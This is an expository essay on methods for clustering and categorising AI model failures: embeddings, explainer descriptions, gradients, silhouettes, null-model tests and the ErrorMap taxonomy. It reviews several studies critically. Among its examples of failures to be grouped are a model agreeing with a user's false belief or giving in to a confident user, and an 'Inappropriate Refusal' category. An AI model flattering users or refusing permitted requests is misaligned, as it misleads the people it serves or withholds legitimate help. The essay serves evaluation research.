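The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count as Watanabe in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay in his 1972 collection *Problems and Projects*, and thought little of similarity as a result. He argued that it can't explain why two performances count as performances of the same piece, or why people expect the future to resemble the past in one way rather than another. Once someone has specified how two things are alike, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, "A and G are similar in cause" only means that they have the same cause.

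Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in. An onlooker notices the bags' shape and color, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. Counting only the important features doesn't remove this dependence in Goodman's view, because importance is itself "a highly volatile matter" that shifts with context and interest.

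W. V. Quine agreed in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that similarity is a murky notion, but he thought that some features matter more than others because they support prediction. Children are born with a rough sense of similarity, or they could never learn a word from a few examples. Quine thought this sense works tolerably well because natural selection removed creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions. Science then improves on it. Zoologists, for example, group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, although it looks more like an ordinary mouse. Quine expected a mature branch of science to replace the general notion of similarity with specific comparisons, such as which molecules two substances share.

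For failures, Quine's test would be whether an evaluator who learns something about one member of a group can predict something about the others. "Happened because the model was pleasing the user" passes if removing the user's opinion fixes F as well as B. The contrived predicate would presumably fail the same test.

This answers the ugly duckling theorem, because not all predicates are equally good at prediction. It answers Goodman only in part, because a hospital and a developer want to predict different things, and the best features for one may be poor for the other. An evaluator still has to specify what the groups should predict, but can then test whether a representation predicts it well.

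### A test on exam solutions

Using a text embedding determines which features count towards similarity, because the embedding places texts by how they are used and not by why somebody made a mistake. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) examined the practical effect of this in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, using engineering students' mistakes in a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. Because the mistakes were human, the results apply to AI failures only by analogy, but the study is still useful here because the scores from human graders provide an independent standard.

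The exam had four problems, and 252 students agreed to take part. They produced 993 solutions, and the researchers dropped one because its file was corrupted. A language model, GPT-5.4, turned each handwritten solution into five different texts. It was not given the official solution or the score, and it was told not to correct or grade anything.

The researchers then computed nine embeddings of every text. One came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and six from versions of a model by the company Jina. The other two came from the internal states of Qwen2.5-Math, a language model for mathematics. For each pair of solutions to the same problem, they measured the angle between the two lists of numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$ by the cosine:

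$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Solutions to the same problem have a lot in common because they are about that problem, which raises all the cosines. The researchers therefore also tried subtracting the average of all solutions before computing the cosine. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1.

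If embeddings capture what graders look for, solutions with similar embeddings should have similar scores. The table gives the best result for each kind of transcription. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking pairs of solutions by embedding similarity and by closeness of scores gives the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The last column is the typical spread (standard deviation) of scores within a cluster, in points.

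| Transcription | What GPT-5.4 wrote | Best rank correlation | Smallest spread within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | the page in plain characters | 0.142 | 2.88 |
| LaTeX | the page with formulas in standard notation | 0.172 | 2.80 |
| Formula narrative | the formulas and calculations in sentences | 0.182 | 2.55 |
| Solution narrative | an account of what the student did | 0.190 | 2.72 |
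| Structured | text, formulas, results, diagrams and method under fixed headings | 0.198 | 2.72 |

These relationships are weak. Squaring the highest correlation gives 0.04, so the order by embedding accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the order by score. Even the pairs with the most similar embeddings differed in score almost as much as two solutions picked at random.

The clusters were little better. The researchers tried every number of clusters from 2 to 80 and kept the one with the least variation in scores, which an evaluator without scores could not do. In the best case they needed about 47 clusters per problem, and 73 percent of the solutions fell into clusters with at least five members. Scores within those clusters still ranged over about seven points. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer conclude that the clusters are "score-enriched but not score-equivalent", and recommend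 them for browsing solutions, not for grading.

How the solutions were transcribed mattered more than the choice of embedding model. The ten best combinations of transcription and embedding had correlations between 0.177 and 0.198, too close to rank. Rewriting a solution as a narrative or under headings gave a clearer, though small, improvement over copying it verbatim.

However, two students can each lose three points for different mistakes, such as a wrong sign and a misread table. Even if embeddings separated these errors perfectly, their correlation with total scores wouldn't show it, so the low correlations don't prove that embeddings miss the errors. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer suggest comparing embeddings with the individual items in the grading scheme, which might match better than total scores.

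### Same wording, different flaw

To separate errors from wording, the researchers also wrote twenty short answers to a question about the work done by a Carnot engine. A Carnot engine is an ideal engine that takes heat from a hot reservoir at temperature $T_H$, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest to a cold reservoir at $T_C$. Five of the answers were correct and said the same thing in different words. The researchers made three flawed copies of each, keeping the wording but introducing one of three errors.

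The errors are serious, even though each changes only a few characters. For reservoirs at 500 and 300 kelvin, they give these results:

| Version | Share of the heat turned into work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $1-T_C/T_H$, in kelvin | 0.40 |
| Celsius | $1-T_C/T_H$, in degrees Celsius | 0.88 |
| Reversed ratio | $1-T_H/T_C$ | −0.67 |
| Rejected heat mistaken for work | $T_C/T_H$ | 0.60 |

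A physics teacher would put the five Celsius answers together, since one explanation would help all five students. The embedding instead grouped answers by wording. In a plot of the twenty answers that pulled similar ones together, each correct answer sat beside its own three flawed copies. Subtracting the average first, which was meant to bring out the differences that matter, made this grouping even more obvious. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compare the embedding to a beginner in physics, who sorts problems by surface features rather than by principle, as an expert would.

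They tested only one embedding model in this way and judged the result from a drawing. The set is also about as hard as possible, because the wording within each group of four is nearly identical. In a real log, answers with the same flaw will often share some vocabulary too. But small differences in AI failures can have large consequences. For example, Failure H in the invented set is an upload page without a security check, and most of its text could match a safe page's.

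### Adding a description of the error

Embedding only the prompts has a more basic problem, which is that the prompt doesn't contain the failure. If two models answer the same question wrongly in different ways, the two failures have identical prompts and therefore identical embeddings. Topic is most of what remains for the algorithm to use. This is the reason for the error notes in *PROBELLM*. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a failure on question $x$ gets the position

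$$z(x)=\mathrm{emb}\big(x \,\Vert\, \mathrm{error}(x)\big)$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other, and emb is an ordinary text embedding (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small). The method relies on the error description to pull failures of the same kind together across topics.

But the text still includes the question, which may well dominate the embedding if it is much longer than the description. Huang and colleagues call these embeddings "failure-aware" but report no comparison with embeddings of the prompts alone, so it isn't clear how much the description changes the groups.

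Their examples suggest that topic still matters. In one cluster, the tested model promises a database design that doesn't store the same information twice, then produces one that does, for instance by listing a book's author in two places. In another, it makes a mistake in one step of a long calculation with 32-bit numbers and carries it through to the end. These clusters describe how the model fails, which makes them much more informative than "databases" and "arithmetic". But each cluster stays within one subject. Both failures could come from the model losing track of its earlier commitments, and the clusters would not show this.

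For GPT-5.2, one of the newest models they tested, Huang and colleagues describe a cluster about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. They take it as a sign that the weaknesses of advanced models are increasingly confined to specialized fields. They may be right, but we would also expect such a cluster if the clusters follow topics and the strongest models fail mostly on obscure ones.

Five people with a computer science background, four of them PhD students, checked the results. In an intruder test, they saw five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also rated the cluster descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for being faithful to the examples, specific and useful.

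The intruder test is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but not that they group failures by cause. A person can spot a spectroscopy question among four database questions without knowing why the model failed on any of them. Huang and colleagues tried to match the intruder to the cluster by "topic difficulty" where possible, but questions matched this way can still be on different topics. A stricter test would use five failures on database questions, four with the same kind of error and one with a different kind.

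The same five people judged about 94 percent of the reference answers correct. On some of the remaining questions, the tested model may have been right but marked wrong, and the error description would then explain a mistake the model didn't make.

To repair the failures they found, Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failed and correct answers, and both models did better on questions they had mostly got wrong. But the mixture came from all the clusters together, so the experiment can't show whether training on part of one cluster repairs the rest of it. Evidence of that would justify calling the cluster a failure mode.

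### Sixteen clusters and sixteen tasks

It is possible to drop the question and cluster only the descriptions, as the researchers behind *The Collaboration Tax* did with failures by pairs of AI agents. GPT-4o-mini wrote 700 descriptions of what had gone wrong. Its instructions were deliberately neutral and listed no types of failure. The researchers then represented each description by TF-IDF, an older method than embeddings, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. In its usual form, the weight of a word $t$ in a description $d$ is

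$$w(t,d)=\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}$ is how often the word occurs in the description, $N$ is the number of descriptions and $\mathrm{df}$ is how many of them contain the word.

This formula gives topic words more weight. Suppose "triangle" occurs in 50 of the 700 descriptions and "confirm" in 350. Using natural logarithms, a single "triangle" weighs 2.64 and a single "confirm" 0.69. Words for what the agents were working on tend to be rarer than words for what they did wrong, so two descriptions about triangles count as similar even if the agents failed in different ways.

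The researchers reinforced this when they chose the number of k-means clusters. Their 32 tasks belonged to three families: spatial puzzles such as mazes, questions about relations, and puzzles with constraints such as seating plans. They chose 16 clusters because it was the smallest number at which each cluster came mostly from one family. They write that going above 16 only split the clusters further within a type of task.

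Choosing the number of clusters this way makes them follow at least the task families. The published clusters follow the tasks more closely than the rule required, because each of the 16 draws most heavily on a different task. If agents had one bad habit across all three families, such as accepting a partner's answer without checking it, this procedure would be unlikely to give that habit a separate cluster.

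The cluster names hint at such habits. One cluster of 109 descriptions, mostly from a cube puzzle, is named "moved without confirming layout". Another of 48 descriptions, mostly from a maze, is named "failed to confirm wall layout". The names sound like the same mistake, but when the researchers sorted the clusters into four stages of conversation, they put the cube failures under not combining what the two agents knew and the maze failures under not asking the partner.

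To their credit, the researchers went beyond the clusters. They had a separate language model, without access to the clusters, judge every conversation on all four stages. It found no failed stage in 13 percent of the failed conversations and at least two in 67 percent, an overlap that k-means cannot represent. The researchers also added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts, which recovered about 38 percent (give or take 14 points) of the performance that the agents lost by working in pairs. The judgments and the experiment are decent evidence that the four stages matter, but that evidence doesn't come from the clusters. The stages might have held up just as well if the 16 clusters had been different.

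### The explainer's own categories

Both *PROBELLM* and *The Collaboration Tax* use a language model to describe failures, and its wording may shape the clusters as much as the failures do. Language models have stock phrases for what goes wrong, such as "failed to verify". If the describing model uses the same phrase for failures with different causes, those failures will end up close together, and the evaluator will mistake the describing model's vocabulary for the structure of the failures.

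Failure B, for example, can be accurately described in two ways, and its group depends on which description the explainer writes. An explainer that sees the conversation and the right answer could write that the model "repeated a common medical misconception", which puts B near A. It could equally write that the model "agreed with the user's false belief", which puts B near F.

The pipelines do little to limit these habits. In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-5.2 generated the test questions, judged the answers and described the errors. In *The Collaboration Tax*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and later named the clusters. It was also one of the eleven models tested, so some of the failures it described were its own. The researchers banned generic words only from the cluster names. By then the clusters had already been formed, using descriptions that had no such restriction.

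The best reply is that every representation contains categories. An embedding of the raw text inherits them from its training data, but nobody can read them there, whereas a reviewer can read the explainer's note on failure B and object to it. Pheneticists defended their tables of traits in much the same way.

The exam study also gives some support for using written descriptions. GPT-5.4 had no access to the scores or official solutions and was instructed not to call anything correct or incorrect. Its narratives still matched the graders' scores slightly better than its verbatim copies did. A model can apparently bring out relevant information by rewriting a text, even without judging whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues give their explainer the right answer, which can improve its descriptions but also makes it easier for the explainer to add its own theory of the mistake.

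An evaluator can test for the problem by having a second model write the explanations and checking whether the same failures still group together. This is worth doing, but agreement would be limited evidence, since language models learn from much the same text and may share stock phrases. A more convincing test treats each explanation as a prediction. If the explanation for B is that the model gave in to a confident user, the evaluator can ask the model the question again as a neutral user to see whether it still fails. The explainer has no influence on that answer, because it comes from the model that failed.

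### Gradients and activations

Another way around the explainer is to take the representation from inside the model that failed. One option is the gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Each number gives how fast the error on a particular question would grow if that parameter increased slightly. Training repairs an error by moving all the parameters $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. If failures $i$ and $j$ have gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, a small step to repair $i$ changes the error $L_j$ on the other failure by about

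$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)-L_j(\theta)\approx-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$$

When the gradients of two failures point in similar directions, repairing one also helps with the other. When they are at right angles, the repair has no effect on the other failure, and when they point in opposite directions, it makes the other failure worse. Gradient similarity therefore predicts how repairing one failure will affect another, which matters to developers.

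The simplest possible model shows what the gradient captures. Suppose a model estimates a drug dose as $\theta\cdot x$, where $x$ lists the patient's features, and the right dose is $y$. With the error defined as $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, the gradient is

$$g=(\theta\cdot x-y)\,x$$

A failure's gradient is the input multiplied by the size and direction of the mistake. If the model gives one patient 10 milligrams too much and a nearly identical patient 10 milligrams too little, an embedding of the two questions places the two failures close together, but their gradients point in opposite directions.

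The formula still includes the input, so topic still affects how similar two failures appear. In this model, two failures whose inputs share no features have gradients at right angles, even if the same flaw caused both. Large networks reuse many of their internal features across subjects, which should reduce the problem, but an evaluator can't assume it disappears.

In a 2021 medical imaging workshop paper, *Gradient Clustering for Subtyping of Prediction Failures*, Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues clustered failures by their gradients. To check whether the resulting types are meaningful, they proposed training the model further on some failures of one type, then measuring how much this fixes other failures of the same type and failures of different types. By this standard, gradient clusters did better than the alternatives on a classification task and an object detection task. One cluster consisted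 of catheters that the model had missed because they were close to the ultrasound probe, a type of failure the researchers considered clinically important.

Gradients have a built-in advantage in this test, because further training works by following gradients. That is fine if the groups are meant for planning repairs, but the result doesn't show that they are harm categories, since a repair can work equally well on trivial and dangerous mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a right answer to measure the error against. Outsiders therefore can't use it on closed models, and it is hard to apply to an agent's unwanted actions, which may have no single right alternative.

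Comparing activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text, does not require a right answer. The researchers made the two Qwen embeddings in the exam study by averaging the last layer's activations over the whole solution. The larger Qwen model produced the highest rank correlation in the study, 0.198, compared with 0.180 for OpenAI's embedding, but the best text embedding was slightly better for clustering. On this evidence, activations are about as good as ordinary embeddings.

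Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's study isn't a fair test of what activations could reveal about AI failures, however. They recorded Qwen's activations as it read students' mistakes, whereas an evaluator of an AI model can record that model's activations as it makes a mistake. Averaging over a whole solution also dilutes a short error, since one wrong sign among hundreds of symbols hardly changes the average.

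Activations also contain the topic, so the model's internal state during failures A and B will reflect that both are about medicine. To remove the topic, an evaluator could run B again with a neutral user and subtract one set of activations from the other. Much of what the two runs share, including the topic, would cancel out, and the remainder would mostly reflect the user's opinion. If the remainders for B, D, F and H pointed in the same direction, the evaluator would have a reason to group them that didn't depend on anyone's description. But the evaluator would have to suspect that the user's opinion matters before choosing that comparison.

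## Whether the data contain groups at all

A representation can capture exactly what an evaluator cares about and still contain no groups. Suppose an assistant gives in to mistaken users more often the harder they push. Its failures then range continuously from slight to heavy pressure, and an evaluator who divides them into "gives in easily" and "gives in eventually" has chosen the boundary. Small, medium and large shirt sizes are similarly useful, but they aren't evidence that there are three kinds of people.

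Most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any. For the whole numbers from 1 to 8, the best k-means solution with k = 2 is 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, and with k = 4 it is four pairs of neighbors. Average linkage builds a tree from any data. HDBSCAN can label every point as noise, but randomly scattered points always have some denser patches, and HDBSCAN may report those as clusters if the minimum cluster size is small.

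In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) distinguishes two aims of clustering. A "realist" aim is to discover structure that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a "constructive" aim is to split the data for some practical reason, in which case it doesn't much matter whether the groups differ in any essential way. An evaluator who divides 10,000 failures among twenty reviewers has a constructive aim, so clustering is adequate even if the failures are spread evenly, with no distinct groups. But saying that a model has twenty failure modes is a realist claim, which the output of k-means can't support on its own.

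### The silhouette

Many evaluators judge their clusters by the silhouette, as Saban did when choosing settings. For item $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of whichever other cluster is nearest. The silhouette of the item is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

An item's silhouette is close to 1 if the item is deep inside a well-separated cluster, 0 if it is on the border between clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The silhouette of a clustering is the average over all items.

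The numbers from 1 to 8, cut in the middle, give these values for the lower half (the upper half mirrors them):

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 4.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 |

The average silhouette score is 0.54, even though the numbers are evenly spaced. Moving the upper half to 11, 12, 13 and 14 opens a gap and raises the average to 0.83. The score therefore responds to gaps, but it can be fairly high without one.

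What counts as a high score also depends on the number of dimensions. Points scattered at random in hundreds of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so $a$ and $b$ are nearly the same and the silhouette is close to 0. Compressing the same points to two dimensions usually raises the silhouette, so silhouettes from different pipelines are hard to compare.

The silhouette is also undefined for a single cluster, because $b$ requires a second one. Evaluators often try every number of clusters from, say, 2 to 30 and keep the one with the best silhouette. This procedure always reports at least two clusters, even when the data form only one.

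Hennig objects that scores of this kind are meant to measure quality in general, without regard to what the clusters are for. One of his examples is a ball of points surrounded by a wide ring, with empty space in between. Most people see two groups. But points on the ring are, on average, about 1.27 times as far from each other as from the center, so if the ball is small, the ring points have negative silhouettes. The score is poor because the ring isn't compact, even though the two groups are clearly separate.

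### Comparing the clusters with a cloud

A silhouette of 0.54 means something only if one knows what data without clusters would have scored. Statisticians find out by simulating such data:

1. They choose a null model, a description of the data in which there are no clusters. A common choice is a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real data.
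2. They draw many artificial data sets from it, each as large as the real one.
3. They run the same clustering procedure on each of them, including the choice of the number of clusters.
4. They count how many of the artificial data sets score at least as well as the real one.

If $B$ is the number of artificial data sets and $m$ of them do at least as well, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}$$

Of the 999 artificial sets, 80 match or beat the real score, which gives a p-value of 0.081. Clusters as distinct as the real ones would appear about 8 percent of the time in data with no groups. That isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

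Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If an evaluator first picked the most promising features or compressed the data, the artificial data must go through the same steps, because those steps can themselves produce clumps. Some researchers shuffle their real data instead of drawing new data, and Saban's *FailureScope* includes a permutation test of this general type.

Rejecting the null model in such a test does not establish that the data contain separate groups. Real data are rarely Gaussian, and a single lopsided or curved cloud may be enough to reject the null model. Failures also tend to form real groups that come from how the evaluator designed the evaluation. If an evaluator wrote fourteen questions and ran each one a hundred times, the embeddings will almost certainly form fourteen clumps, one per question, and the test will reject any smooth null model.

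### Four subtypes of depression

A case from psychiatry shows why this test matters. Psychiatrists diagnose depression from symptoms, and many suspect that the diagnosis covers several different illnesses. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes that they could tell apart in brain scans. The subtypes also predicted which patients would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that uses magnetic pulses. The study used scans of more than 1,100 patients and healthy people. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, a review of brain imaging in teenagers, called the results promising.

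The clusters came from 220 patients. For each patient, the scans gave about 35,000 numbers, each measuring how closely the activity of two brain regions rose and fell together. Drysdale and colleagues kept fewer than 180 of these, the ones that correlated best with the patients' symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of brain measurements and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains that this step is attractive because brain scans vary with age, sex and brain size, and it steers the clustering toward differences related to the illness. The first two weighted sums placed each patient on a plane, and hierarchical clustering divided the plane into four groups.

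Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, pointed out that nobody had tested whether the patients came from one continuous distribution. They followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both, selecting 150 of 37,675 brain measurements and matching them with 17 symptoms. At first the results looked much like the original ones, with extremely high correlations and a best solution of three clusters.

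Then they tested both results, comparing the clusters with what a single Gaussian would produce. Neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant.

This procedure almost guarantees high correlations. Among tens of thousands of measurements, some will correlate with the symptoms by chance, and the selection step keeps those. With 150 adjustable weights and only 187 patients, canonical correlation analysis can then fit nearly any data.

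This doesn't show that the four original subtypes are false. Drysdale's patients were mostly in hospital with depression that had resisted treatment, whereas 30 percent of the Dutch patients were not actively depressed when scanned. Dinga and colleagues reached similar conclusions after leaving out the patients who had only anxiety, but the two samples still differ. They also didn't try to replicate the prediction of who responds to magnetic stimulation. They conclude that the evidence for distinct subtypes calls for caution, which seems right.

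The clusters could predict treatment response even if the data contain no distinct groups. If response varies smoothly across the plane, any division of the plane into four will give groups with different response rates. In 2024, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reported one subtype that did better with behavioral treatment and another that did better on the drug venlafaxine, again with a call for caution. If groups like these only divide a continuum, doctors could still use them to choose treatments, but it would be a mistake to look for a separate cause for each.

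### Kleinberg's theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) defines a clustering method as a rule that takes the distances between all pairs of items and returns a partition. It proposes three properties that any such method ought to have and proves that no method has all three. The three properties therefore cannot serve together as a general definition of good clustering that might settle such disputes.

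- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition. Switching from inches to centimeters should make no difference.
- *Richness.* Every possible partition is the answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency.* If someone takes the clusters that the method found, moves members of the same cluster closer together and moves different clusters further apart, the method still returns the same clusters.

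Three failures are enough to show the conflict. Richness requires that some set of distances makes the method keep all three apart and that another makes it group them together. Suppose the method separates them when the three distances are 1, 1 and 1, and groups them when the distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying the second set by ten gives 1, 1 and 2, and by scale invariance the three failures still form one group.

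When the distances are 1, 1 and 1, each failure is its own cluster, so every distance is between clusters. Changing the distances to 1, 1 and 2 only increases one of them, so by consistency the three failures must stay in separate clusters. The method would therefore have to return both one cluster and three clusters for the same distances.

The same contradiction follows for any distances the method treats as "all together", because multiplying them by a large enough factor makes each at least as large as the corresponding distance in the "all apart" set.

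In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David disagree with people who read the theorem as proof that clustering is arbitrary. They blame the result on consistency, which they think requires too much. They draw six clusters that become three after a change that consistency permits. The same thing happens on a line if six tight clumps at positions 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 move to 0, 10, 1000, 1010, 2000 and 2010. No distance between clumps has shrunk, so a consistent method must still return six clusters, but most people would now say there are three. The six clusters are as good as they were before, but three clusters are now better.

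Ackerman and Ben-David therefore suggest scoring partitions instead of defining a method that returns one. Their version of consistency requires only that such a change not lower the original partition's score, and the scores of other partitions may rise more. The three properties are then compatible, which they prove with a measure called the relative margin. They pick one representative from each cluster and divide every other item's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. A lower average ratio means a better clustering.

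Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the number of clusters beforehand. A method that always returns two groups can never return "all apart" or "all together" for three failures, so the argument above doesn't apply to it. Single linkage, which keeps joining the two groups whose nearest members are closest, satisfies scale invariance and consistency if it stops at a set number of groups, but it doesn't satisfy richness. That number still has to be chosen, and it can't be chosen by minimizing the k-means sum, because splitting a cluster almost always lowers the sum, which reaches zero when every failure is its own centroid. The sum is useful for comparing partitions only if they have the same number of groups.

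Neither fixing the number of clusters nor using a quality measure settles whether an evaluator's failures contain groups. Fixing the number assumes an answer. Quality measures rank ways of dividing the data, but Ackerman and Ben-David's richness requirement explicitly leaves out the partition with only one cluster. An evaluator can use such a measure to find the best division, but still needs a null model to test whether the data contain groups at all.

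### Clusters for a purpose

Hennig doubts that any definition could serve every user. He lists thirteen things people may want from clusters, including small distances within clusters, large distances between them, a good central example for each, stability, and a low number of groups. Some of these conflict, because a dense, connected region can stretch so far that its ends have little in common, as with the range from slight to heavy pressure. Someone who wants to show users one representative picture for each group of images needs compact clusters with a typical member, and may have to accept hardly any gap between clusters.

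The choice of clustering method still isn't arbitrary, because anyone can check how well a method serves a stated purpose. Hennig writes that clustering becomes scientific "not through uniqueness but through transparent and open communication".

Hennig also points out that real categories need not show up as clusters. Men and women are different groups, but their answers to an attitude survey may overlap completely. Two bell-shaped distributions can also lie so close together that their sum has only one peak. So even if a set of failures clusters no better than a featureless cloud of points, the model may still have two distinct ways of failing that this representation doesn't separate.

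### Students' mistakes and models' mistakes

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared model failures with human failures on the same problems, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether model failures form groups. They took 14 high-school exam problems, on topics such as trigonometric functions and sequences, with 16 students' solutions to each. Seven fairly small language models, instructed to act as high-school students, wrote the same number of solutions, 224. Human experts graded both sets step by step.

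Mao and colleagues wanted to explain why language models are bad at grading students' solutions. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the graders, matched the experts' scores exactly on 67.6 percent of the models' solutions but only 37.7 percent of the students'. Perhaps models make a limited range of familiar mistakes, while students make more varied ones. To test this, the researchers extracted the passages where solutions lost points, 278 from students and 328 from models, and computed an embedding of each.

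| Measure | Students' errors | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.334 | 0.518 |
| Average distance to the nearest neighbors | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Best number of groups in a mixture model | 6 | 27 |

(A mixture model describes the data as several overlapping Gaussian clouds. The researchers chose the number of clouds by a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional cloud.)

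The models' errors are more tightly grouped than the students' by all three measures. A second embedding model, from a different family, gave silhouettes of 0.35 for students and 0.49 for models, so the difference isn't specific to one embedding model. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find failure modes by clustering, because language models seem to repeat the same kinds of errors, at least in high-school mathematics.

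This is evidence that the two sets of errors differ, but not that either contains separate groups. Mao and colleagues used the students as their baseline and didn't compare either set with data without clusters. That comparison might not have helped much, because both sets come from the same 14 problems. Passages about the same problem share notation and vocabulary, so both sets probably contain clusters that correspond to the problems. Clustering the errors within each problem would be more informative.

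The number of authors could explain part of the difference. Only seven models wrote the sixteen model solutions to each problem, so each model answered the same problem about twice, in some cases at settings that leave little room for variation. If a model makes the same mistake twice in nearly the same words, the two passages form a tight group. Sixteen different students are less likely to repeat a mistake in such similar words.

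One of the researchers' checks fits this suspicion. Because their main embedding model belongs to the Qwen family, they repeated the analysis without the three Qwen models that had written solutions. The silhouette of the remaining errors fell to 0.42, which cut the difference from the students' silhouette by about half. With the other embedding model, the difference shrank less, from 0.14 to 0.10. The models' errors still had the higher silhouette in both cases, but the size of the difference evidently depends on which models are included. Sixteen different models, each solving a problem once, would make a fairer comparison.

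The 27 groups in the table are not 27 failure modes. With the second embedding model, the best number of groups rose from 6 to 11 for students and from 27 to 30 for models, and 30 was the largest number the researchers tried. Hennig explains that such counts are fragile because a mixture model can use several Gaussians to describe a real group more closely if that group isn't quite Gaussian. The number of Gaussians can therefore grow without any new groups in the data.

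### Seventeen categories without overlap

Silhouettes and null models require distances. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, do without them and have a language model, gpt-oss-120b, invent the categories. ErrorMap is the method:

1. The model reads a failed answer together with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the failed answer against the list. Then it picks out the first major error and gives it a short label, such as "Omission of Required Ingredient List".
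2. It receives the labels in batches of up to 500, with the number of times each occurs, and drafts at most 25 categories. It revises them as further batches arrive and reviews the final list.
3. It assigns each label to the one category that fits best.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 inside each category to produce subcategories.

The researchers produced ErrorAtlas by applying this method to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of the failures, roughly 7,000, and obtained 17 categories. The most common is "Missing Required Element", with 15.6 percent of the failures, followed by "Specification Misinterpretation" with 11.5 percent and "Logical Reasoning Error" with 9.1 percent.

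Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that, even with a limited sample, "no overlaps were observed" between the categories. They suggest that the method may therefore be good at merging similar errors and not sensitive to sample size. But in the prompt for step 2, they instruct the model to list mutually exclusive categories with "No overlap or contradiction" and to avoid vague ones like "Miscellaneous". In the prompt for step 3, they instruct it not to give an error more than one category. A capable model following these instructions would return distinct categories whether or not the failures fall into separate kinds. The lack of overlap is therefore not evidence for the method, just as it isn't for k-means, which never returns overlapping groups.

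The categories seem to overlap. The description of "Specification Misinterpretation" includes badly formatted parameters, which could equally go under "Output Formatting Error". The researchers call error categories "inherently soft". Their example is a model that says mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, which might be a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do. One subcategory of "Inappropriate Refusal" is called "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", which is apparently the opposite mistake and one that would be important for a safety evaluator to keep separate.

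This scheme would probably sort the eight invented failures by form, putting the false claims under "Factual Error" and the missing steps under "Missing Required Element", so each category would contain failures from both causes.

The researchers validated their categories in several ways, including by measuring coverage. They report that 95.2 percent of 7,049 failures fit one of the categories. (Their counts of the remaining failures are inconsistent. The text lists one under "Other" and 48 under "Hard to Analyze", but the percentages in their statistics imply about 56 and 11.) High coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, though. For example, sorting failures by the first letter of the answer would cover nearly all of them.

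In the accuracy test, a second language model chose whether a failure better fit its assigned category or another picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a random alternative is usually a poor fit. It is easy to tell a computation error from an inappropriate refusal, and the doubtful cases are between similar categories, such as formatting and misread specifications. Using the second-best category as the alternative would have tested whether those boundaries exist.

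To test robustness, the researchers rebuilt the categories under different conditions and matched the new lists to the old one by hand. With a reworded prompt and a 15 percent sample, 88 percent of the original categories reappeared. With a 5 percent sample and a smaller model, only 52 percent did. The second result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that sample size hardly matters, and the researchers concede that the amount of data may be critical when the sample is small. Since they also changed the model, it is unclear which change caused the drop. They also matched categories loosely, for example by counting "Incorrect Data Handling" as the counterpart of "Unit Conversion Error".

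The labels from step 1 are less stable than the categories. When the researchers reworded the prompt for that step and read 100 pairs of labels, 25 percent of the pairs described different errors. The later steps use only these labels. Broad categories can hide some of this variation, because two different labels may fall in the same category, but the boundaries between categories probably can't be more precise than the labels.

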